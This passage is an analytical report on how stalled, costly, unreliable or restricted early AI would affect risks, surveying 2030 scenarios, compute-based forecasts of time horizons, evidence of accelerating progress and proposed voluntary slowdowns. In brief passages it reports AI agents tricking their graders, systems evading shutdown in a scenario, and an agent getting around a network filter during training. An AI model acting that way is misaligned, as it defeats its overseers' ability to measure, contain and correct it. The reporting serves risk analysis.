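# If early AI is stalled, expensive, unreliable or restricted: what each limit does to the risks and how long it may last

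## The four limits and the forecasts they depart from

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often treat several developments as one. In these forecasts, AI reaches human level, meaning it can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. It then keeps improving, gets cheap enough to run in huge numbers, works reliably and spreads through the economy. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a similar scenario called Take-Off, in which, from 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task, errors are very rare, and low running costs let employers automate widely.

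Real systems pass human level at some tasks while still below it at others. But much of what people hope for or fear from AI depends on the later steps, any of which could fail. A limit here is one of four conditions that early AI of about human level could be in: stalled, expensive, unreliable or restricted.

### The four limits

A stall is a period in which the best systems stop gaining ability, or gain it far more slowly than before. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), compares a stall in AI to the history of passenger aircraft. Their speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises so steeply near the sound barrier that going faster made little sense. A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon,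 which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. In a complete stall, the time horizon stops growing.

AI is expensive when its price keeps people from using it for work it could do. That price comes from training compute, the computation used to build a model, and inference compute, the computation used to run it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of training a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) at about $500 million, with $1 billion to $10 billion projected for the next generation. A developer pays that once per model, but inference costs recur with every task and grow when a model works through a problem in many steps before answering. For example, the general-purpose agents (AI systems that act in software on a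 user's behalf) in *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), are slow and costly to run because they must keep taking snapshots of the user's screen.

Reliability is how often a system succeeds at a task it is able to do, and how consistently it does so when the task is repeated. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, could complete software tasks of 217 minutes half the time, but Hobbs and colleagues report that for an 80% success rate the limit was 26 minutes. A user who can check the work and discard the failures can therefore give it much longer tasks than a user who needs it to succeed 80% of the time. Bengio and colleagues think that even 80% is probably too low for unsupervised work in many professions.

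AI is restricted when its developer or a government decides who may use it. In Take-Off, the US government at first has sole access to the leading systems. Its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance get limited access several months later, and the public several months after that. This wait is an example of capability lag, the time between a capability first appearing in a frontier model and appearing in models that others can obtain. An open-weight model is at the other extreme. Its developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it, and nobody can recall it after release.

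None of these limits implies another. A small model that runs on a phone can cost almost nothing and still make up facts. Take-Off combines the fastest progress in its set with tight restriction, while Open Frontier, a scenario from the same office, combines slow progress with models that almost anyone can get. The limits do affect one another. For example, extra inference compute lets a model check its own work, and investors who tire of high costs can bring on a stall. But each of these causal claims needs its own argument in each case.

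### The five risks

This report examines how the four limits affect five kinds of risk. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or reverse. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do harm, such as running a ransomware campaign or getting help with a biological weapon. Concentration of power means a few people, firms or governments gaining lasting dominance over others. An accident is unintended harm that people can still halt, such as an agent deleting its operator's documents. Economic harm covers lost jobs, falling wages and the damage from a financial bust if AI earns less than investors expected.

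Bengio and colleagues sort the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks that come from wide deployment. They put both unreliable behaviour and loss of control under malfunctions. These two need separating here because a limit can make one more likely and the other less. An agent that keeps losing track of its task will cause more accidents, but for the same reason it may be bad at evading its operators for long. The systemic category covers labour markets and human autonomy but has no chapter on concentration of power, which is central to CFG.

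### How wide the range for 2030 is

Hobbs and colleagues wrote four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics, reviewed evidence up to October 2025 and took comments from an OECD expert group. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios. Each scenario has scores for nine abilities, from language to robotic intelligence, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, the best systems still have those scores in 2030. If it accelerates, they reach 5 on everything except physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, where they reach 4.

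The scenarios also include time horizons for mid-2030, all at a 50% success rate. For software tasks, they start from a horizon that had been doubling about every seven months.

| Scenario | Assumption about the time horizon | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Web navigation, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice its observed value | 4 hours | 4 minutes |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 1 hour |
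| Progress continues | Doublings keep their present pace | 24 days | 14 days |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | over a month | over a month |

Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so a day in their figures is 24 hours. Two days of software work therefore means about 48 hours of labor, more than a working week.

Small changes in the assumptions change the results a lot. Under the slowing rule, a doubling time that starts at seven months grows to about twenty months by the fifth doubling. The authors call the 10% speed-up in the last row fairly arbitrary. They calculate that the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 with a 30% speed-up per doubling, in 2034 with a 3% speed-up, and by 2037 with no speed-up.

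The description of the stall is the most outdated of the four. The Government Office for Science cites a measurement by METR, a group that tests AI models, of about 12 hours for software tasks in February 2026, three times the ceiling in the table. The OECD published the paper that same month. AI could still stall, but at a higher level than Hobbs and colleagues had in mind.

The scenarios cover only AI's abilities, so they don't include an assessment of risk, and neither price nor access varies between them. Reliability does vary, but mostly in step with ability. Made-up facts remain a problem if progress stalls, become occasional if it slows, and give way to high accuracy if it continues. The closest example of a brilliant but unreliable AI is a variant called Forgetful AI, which is strong at most tasks but tends to fail at those that require it to learn something new and retain it.

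Bengio and colleagues present the same four scenarios and reach the same conclusion, that by 2030 progress could slow, level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. They find little agreement among experts about which will happen. Their conclusion should not count as independent support, because Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, was one of the nine people the OECD interviewed, and Hobbs and colleagues thank that report's writing team for its input.

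According to the safety report, models of 2025 managed software tasks of about 30 minutes at the stricter 80% success rate. A doubling every seven months would bring that to several hours by 2027 or 2028 and to days by 2030. For the fast end of the range, the report cites a pilot study that asked how likely it was that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two in the next few years. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting skills) gave 8%. The report gives two figures for how much training compute for the largest models will grow by 2030. Its summary projects growth of up to 125-fold without hitting hard limits, while the chapter behind it projects about 3,000-fold if the present trend holds. At the fivefold yearly growth in that chapter, 125-fold growth would take three years and 3,000-fold about five.

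### What slower progress does to the risks

The Government Office for Science describes many risks in its slowest scenarios. It made its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed the inconsistent ones and voted on the remaining 13 to choose five. For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the evidence and the stories and separated out labour displacement as a sixth uncertainty, alongside capability, access to models, security, adoption and global cooperation. Each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on all six. The office gives no likelihoods, and it leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can test policies against the scenarios.

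Two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, share the lowest capability score but end very differently. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of compute, good data and better model designs. Its security score is 4, where 5 is safest. Defenders mostly keep up with attackers, job losses stay within certain roles and sectors, and the main economic harm is a market correction that temporarily slows growth. In Open Frontier, a geopolitical conflict cuts the supply of chips, and businesses move to cheap open-weight models that nearly match the best closed ones. Its security score is 2. Criminal groups and states automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and employers in exposed sectors lay off many junior staff.

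Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ most obviously in access, which scores 3 in the first and 5 in the second. The office explains how open access could lead to harm, since open-weight models are harder to monitor and users can easily remove the safeguards. But businesses in Open Frontier also give their systems more autonomy, and governments cooperate less. The office also chose the scores itself, to create contrasting futures. The pair is therefore a good argument that slow progress and serious harm can occur together, but a much weaker argument that open access would cause the harm.

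The office also finds that AI's practical abilities could keep growing through a significant slowdown, as firms find new ways to build AI into products and workflows. In Slow Burn, the developers turn to this work after the market falls. An employer might therefore see AI get better at the job for years after the underlying models had more or less stopped improving. The office does not extend this finding to a complete stall, because even its lowest capability score represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

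Two of the limits have no score of their own. Reliability is part of the capability score, and cost is part of the access score, where high prices and contained releases are both at the bottom of the scale. That leaves no way to score a system that is powerful but unreliable, or one that is on open sale but that only large firms can afford.

CFG describes its five scenarios with two variables, pace and centralisation. Pace is whether AI-automated research drives rapid progress or progress levels off and narrower applications take over. Centralisation is whether a single actor dominates development or several compete. The scenarios come from a larger exercise that CFG ran from August 2024 to April 2025. Its analysts cut 25 candidate factors down to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether anyone has published the weights of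 a very large model. The answers can be combined in 512 ways. With advice from outside experts, the analysts discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest. None of the nine questions is about price. One is about reliability, specifically whether agents can dependably carry out ordinary office tasks of more than five steps.

In Plateau, the slow scenario, developers run short of good data, agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and funding dries up. A leading company then bets on one last enormous training run, and the scenario's two endings depend on whether it succeeds. In the first, the run disappoints and AI shares crash. Society gets years to adapt to cheap and useful tools, and large organisations keep up with a rise in cybercrime. In the second, the run succeeds and an open-weight developer matches it four months later.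 A research collective soon breaks the model's safeguards, and ransomware overwhelms retailers and town governments. CFG classes both endings as Plateau, but the worst harm in the second comes from a breakthrough that ends the plateau and from open weights that spread the result.

Before writing its scenarios, CFG reasoned that where AI cannot automate AI research, systems are less likely to become highly capable and act on their own, so loss of control is less of a concern and alignment (getting AI to share its developers' goals) matters less. In Open Frontier, by contrast, operators occasionally lose control of systems that then gather resources and evade shutdown, even though the scenario has the lowest capability score the Government Office for Science uses. The disagreement is partly about how capable AI is after slow progress. The agents in Plateau make basic errors and lose track during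 long workflows, whereas those in Open Frontier outperform human experts at cybersecurity. On either view, a stall guards against loss of control only if it comes early enough. The scenarios cannot establish how early that is, because their capability levels were chosen in advance.

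## What could stall AI progress, and whether it is happening

Whether and when AI progress stalls depends on whether developers can keep getting enough chips, electricity, money, data and research ideas to improve their models. CFG estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these give an effective gain of 12 to 15 times a year. Most of CFG's figures date from 2023 to 2025, and CFG warns that scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as compute and data grow) are observations about the past and could stop holding.

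### How a shortage of each input would slow progress

A shortage of chips would force developers to train smaller models and run fewer experiments. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips in Taiwan, and CFG cites forecasters who see a 30% chance that China will invade the island before 2035. TSMC plans to move 30% of its most advanced production to Arizona, but a war would still threaten most of it. Developers could keep using the chips they already had, but they would have to delay much larger training runs.

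Electricity is a slower constraint. A company cannot use its chips without a site and power for them, and local opposition makes sites harder to find. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. The study in her title is AI100, Stanford University's assessment of the field by a panel of experts every five years. The panel found that building data centres is straining supplies of energy and fresh water.

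Money could run out sooner than chips or power, because developers spend it well before they earn it back. CFG cites an estimate that OpenAI may not have positive cash flow until 2029. Until then, the company needs investors who believe in later profits. The AI100 panel concluded that AI is "not yet paying its way", since its effects don't show up in national economic data or in companies' returns. If investors lost patience, compute could still grow as chips got cheaper, but more slowly than it would with rising budgets.

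The panel also thinks that developers are running short of new, high-quality data. They can partly replace it with synthetic data, which is written by models, but this works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes how far this kind of training went in 2025. In about ten months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from 5% to 25%, and the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath rose from 10% to 25%. Developers achieved this largely without bigger training runs, so the paper considers continued improvement more likely than a plateau. But its examples all have answers that are easy to check. A data shortage could therefore cause a partial stall, where AI keeps getting better at mathematics and code but improves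 more slowly at work that can't be graded automatically.

Research ideas are the hardest input to measure. They may get scarcer as researchers use up the easy ones. Testing new ideas also takes compute, so a chip shortage would mean fewer tested ideas.

### Why the time horizon may follow compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a mathematical model of the connection between compute and AI time horizons. It starts from the growth of time horizons and of the compute OpenAI used for research and training, both of which were roughly exponential up to 2025.

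Let Y be the time horizon, C the training compute and A the quality of the algorithms, measured by how much further each unit of compute goes than it used to. The first equation is

Y = F(A × C)

The time horizon depends only on the product of A and C, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms helps exactly as much as doubling the compute. F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

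rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas, and λ measures how much it helps to run more experiments. Because β is positive, ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so each further 1% improvement takes more experiments.

Dividing the second equation by A gives the percentage growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This rate is steady only if E^λ and A^β grow at the same pace, so algorithms settle at a growth rate λ/β times that of experimental compute. With compute growing as fast as it has, the adjustment takes months.

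The growth of the time horizon is the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithms, multiplied by a factor ε. This factor is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. If developers keep splitting their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, the sum simplifies to

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total compute

Both growth rates were about constant in the period studied, so ε must have been constant too. If ε stays constant, the time horizon will grow in proportion to compute.

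For example, suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, close to the recent pace, which *METR Time Horizons* puts at about 3.5 months per doubling for models released since 2024. The time horizon would then grow eightfold in a year. If the growth rate of compute halves, for instance from fourfold to twofold a year, the doubling time becomes eight months and the time horizon grows only 2.8-fold in a year. Starting from the 12 hours that METR measured in February 2026, the time horizon after two years would be 768 hours at the old pace and 96 hours at the new one. If compute stopped growing entirely, some progress would still be possible under the second equation, because researchers could keep experimenting on the chips they had, but each improvement would take longer than the last.

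To test the theory, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes, which share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If ε is constant, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. The researchers ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, somewhat less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred the other time horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model and benchmark. The slope explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for these starting levels, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

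The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the larger models with less text relative to their size. In the models behind METR's trend, that ratio probably stayed closer to constant. Correcting for the difference raised the fit to 95%. The authors don't consider the result decisive, since it comes from two families and shows some signs of diminishing returns. The comparison also can't test the second equation, which assumes a rate at which more experimental compute leads to better algorithms, because the algorithms are the same within each family.

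The forecast is based on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported in the press. Under these projections, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI that can complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate the delay is seven years, because AI reaches that milestone later and more of the progress towards it has to happen during the slow period.

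These dates are based on the old doubling time of seven months. If the time horizon doubled every four months instead, it would grow from 12 hours to a calendar month (730 hours) in about two years. That would be early 2028, around when OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. A compute shortage after 2028 may therefore come too late to delay this milestone by much, though it could still delay longer tasks and higher success rates.

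Whitfill and colleagues assume throughout their model that research is limited only by compute, never by labour. In the second equation, extra researchers make no difference, whether they are people or AI systems. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software faster and faster without needing more chips. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their model would fail once such a process began. In an appendix, they add human researchers as a second input and find that the result still holds if the number of researchers grows as fast as compute. The appendix's equation also implies that AI could keep progress going while compute growth slowed, if it made research labour grow much faster.

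### Signs of faster progress

There is some evidence that AI has started to do this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining the company, held about 15 interviews, and seen internal figures on training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. The main finding, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, is that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is very uncertain about this and would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

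The public evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods of analysis gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. All these estimates are above 1, so none of them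 points to a slowdown at Anthropic.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from using AI in research. This counts against the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which the pace of progress can double only if compute growth also doubles. It doesn't refute the model, because the model also includes experimental compute, which could have grown faster than training compute.

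Others give AI less credit for Anthropic's acceleration. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of it came from catching up with competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it. Anthropic's employees, by contrast, estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considers this very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people answered with little effort and faster individuals don't speed up the whole company to the same degree.

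METR also looked for bottlenecks that could hold Anthropic back within 12 months and found no significant ones in algorithms, data, or compute for training or experiments. But its view changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident that it caught everything. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. METR searched for technical bottlenecks, so its findings are little evidence against a stall caused by a market crash or a war over Taiwan.

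The original Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide to the industry as a whole. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. The rise is fast and fairly steady, with no sign of a stall and less acceleration than METR found at Anthropic.

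### Signs that real work is improving more slowly

Naam doubts that such scores reflect real work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their models succeed at internal tasks of different lengths. From this data, Naam finds that the time horizon, meaning the length of task the models complete 80% of the time, is about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for faulty tools and for researchers who gave the AI ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. Time horizons estimated from the capabilities index are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

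Part of this gap comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full factor of ten still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. That is a large error for anyone planning to use these systems, but at one doubling every four months it is only about eight months of progress. The gap would matter much more if it kept growing, as Naam argues it does. He writes that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

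Google has published internal figures for only one period, so the evidence of a trend comes from OpenAI alone. The researchers also choose which tasks to give the models, and they may choose harder and vaguer ones as the models improve. That would lower the success rate at any given task length even if the models were getting better. The internal data are therefore good evidence that benchmark time horizons exaggerate what AI can do in practice, but weaker evidence that progress has slowed.

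An earlier prediction was also a little too high. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used capability scores to estimate that Anthropic's Claude Mythos would manage tasks of about six hours at 80% success. The METR chart that Naam reproduces shows four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. At the recent pace of progress, the gap is two or three months, which could easily be noise.

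The AI100 panel doubts scaling as a method, but its view is compatible with rapid progress. Constantin reports that the panel thinks frontier compute has become too expensive and expects the next advances to come from smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. METR found no shortage of compute or data, but this doesn't contradict the panel, because METR looked only one year ahead at one very well-funded company.

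OpenAI's history suggests that one source of AI progress can nearly run out without causing a stall. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its models' scores on log-perplexity, a measure of prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower scores are better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's score of 0.99 means that its average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

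The scores measure pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve has this shape only because of how the scores were measured, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on only a small amount of data. If the curve is roughly right, though, someone who tracked only pretraining would have thought AI progress had stalled, even though models were learning to reason during those years.

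According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes its faster pretraining progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. This account fits Whitfill and colleagues better than METR's findings at Anthropic do. The two companies may really differ, or it may be very hard to tell how much AI contributed.

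### Stalls by choice

Developers could also slow down deliberately. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026), but they did not ask for a pause (The Decoder). They were concerned that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone.

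OpenAI slowed down voluntarily for short periods. In August it announced that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, after an agent got around a network filter during training. These pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop for safety reasons, but not that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its position.

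On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as supporters, and US President Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang as opponents. Anthropic kept training models, and METR's report includes an internal one whose training run finished in September or October.

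Pachocki's more specific proposal, published on 22 November, is that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not pass until they can monitor AI better. One possible condition for passing it is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Pachocki argues that new abilities arrive unpredictably as perplexity falls. Free Press Journal reports that an OpenAI model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and that Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70. He also thinks AI could help produce a large number of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

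Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on perplexity would also cover developers who get better models out of the same chips. But it would miss improvements made after pretraining. Reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a developer could stay at the limit and keep making progress, much as OpenAI seems to have done from 2023 to 2025.

Comparing companies would also be difficult. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different labs are not directly comparable. Pachocki himself, quoted in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, says that text is never fully predictable, so perplexity has a lowest possible score, which nobody knows. Near that floor, perplexity would fall more and more slowly, while each small drop could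 bring a larger jump in ability. A flattening curve would then look like a stall even if ability was rising quickly.

Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the plan. For now, several industry leaders say they want the possibility of a long voluntary stall, but none has committed to one. The effects of such a stall would also depend on how much unused potential built up during it.

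### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of slower progress often still assume a lot of progress. *METR Time Horizons* includes a projection in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026, but even at that rate the time horizon would more than triple every year. The forecasters in the pilot study cited earlier thought a sharp acceleration unlikely, which doesn't imply that they expected a stall, since they could have expected the current pace to continue.

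In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about AI, asked its panel about artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. The other 20% covers futures without that agreement, including those with a very long stall. If such AI arrives by 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

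These dates are hard to reconcile with the trend in time horizons. Even if the time horizon doubles only every seven months from 12 hours, it would reach the length of a whole working life by about 2033. Someone who expects general intelligence in 2050 must think that progress will slow a great deal, or that success at long software tasks is weak evidence of how AI would do in most other jobs. The institute itself says that recent benchmark results suggest the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

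## Whether progress would stop near human level

A chip shortage or a market crash could stall AI at any level of ability. Progress would stop near human level in particular only because of an obstacle connected with human ability or a coincidence of timing.

"Human level" is also a very wide band. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, June 2026, since revised) starts it at the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. The report calls a system superintelligent only if, on virtually any task, it outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A skilled professional, the best specialist in the world and a whole research institute all fall between these two points. Because abilities are uneven, a system that has just reached the median on its weakest tasks will be far above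 it on others.

### The case for a ceiling

People wrote most of the text that a language model learns from in pretraining. Developers then improve the model partly with people's ratings of its answers. This works as long as the raters have better judgment than the model. Once they don't, they may be unable to tell an excellent answer from a plausible one, and further training of this kind stops helping. Genewein and colleagues describe a broader difficulty, the evaluation problem. Nobody has a fast, general test of ability above human level, and AI systems strongly optimized to score well on a test tend to exploit its flaws.

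Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, suspects a deeper limit, called the abstraction barrier. Today's models get concepts such as force and causality from human writing. Lerchner argues that computation cannot discover basic new concepts without an agent that experiences the physical world. The report gives the example of a modern model trained only on science from before Newton, and calls it highly improbable that this model would arrive at general relativity. That is probably right, but no individual scientist of that era would have got there either, because it took many people, several centuries and a lot of experiments. The example is therefore better evidence that conceptual leaps are hard in general than that they are harder for machines.

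Ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the US in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model of this, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad objects that rapid growth often slows. A 1960 model, for example, predicted that the human population would become infinite by 2026. This is a good argument against an intelligence explosion, but a weaker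 argument that progress would stop near human level. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law despite an eighteenfold drop in research productivity, because companies put in far more money and people. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence.

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a related case that an intelligence explosion is impossible. According to Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet thinks that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in our civilisation, and that the current limit on it is our environment. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he accepts that systems can improve themselves but doesn't expect an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

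Physical experiments are a likely bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research is somewhere in between. Its experiments run on computers, but they keep getting larger, and better chips still have to be manufactured.

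### The case against a ceiling

Game-playing programs did not stop improving at human level. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games. It used its neural network to search for good moves, trained the network on the results, and searched again with the better network. No step in this loop depended on human opinion, so the method kept working after the program became better than any person. An earlier system, AlphaGo, played a highly effective move in 2016 that surprised expert commentators.

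Games are an unusually easy case because the rules are fixed and a program can always determine who won. Superhuman play shows that human ability isn't a natural maximum, but it doesn't establish that AI will surpass people at tasks where success is hard to measure.

Machines also have advantages that grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues list six: AI can take in information faster, think faster, hold more in working memory, move from one computer to another, make exact copies of itself with everything it has learned, and share experience directly between copies. They conclude that AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems. But most of these advantages are in speed and quantity, and it is an open question how much smarter a group of near-identical copies would be than one of them, since human organisations gain a lot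 from having members who know different things.

Having more researchers does help as ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Genewein and colleagues assume that effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. That would offset the fall in research productivity that the semiconductor industry saw over four decades, but only for the thinking part of research, because the extra researchers would still have to share the computers for their experiments.

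### Routes past human level and what could block them

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could scale up models, data and compute, as they do now, though the returns may diminish. They could find new algorithms or entirely new designs, which are nearly impossible to forecast. Many human-level systems could work together as automated companies or markets. Or AI could improve AI, by writing better code, by producing better training data, or by dividing work among specialists and reinvesting the savings. Developers can pursue all four at once, and would probably look harder for new designs if scaling stopped working. The report also lists seven frictions:

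| Friction | What it would slow | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data runs out | Scaling, especially pretraining | Synthetic data, simulations, learning by trial and error |
| Money, chips and energy can't keep up | Scaling, and new algorithms much less | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency |
| Large pretrained neural networks aren't enough | Scaling and gradual changes to current designs | New designs |
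| Research gets harder | New algorithms and self-improvement | More and better AI researchers |
| Abstraction barrier | Gains in individual models, and self-improvement, which would have to wait for physical experiments | Groups of AI systems, learning from the physical world |
| Evaluation problem | Self-improvement and other training above human level | Tests that AI builds, contests between systems |
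| Deliberate slowdown | All four routes | Economic and military competition |

The authors leave open how strong each friction is. Only the abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem depend directly on what people can do. Most of the others could limit progress well below human level or far above it.

### When self-improvement fades out

Recursive improvement means that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up research further. But because ideas get harder to find, each advance takes more effort than the last. The process sustains itself only if each gain adds more research effort than the next gain requires. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Gains compound from one generation of AI to the next if the number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. The number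 need not pass 1 at any particular level of ability, so AI could reach human level without setting off an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close current AI is to this point. A simplified form of their condition is

r × u × s > 1

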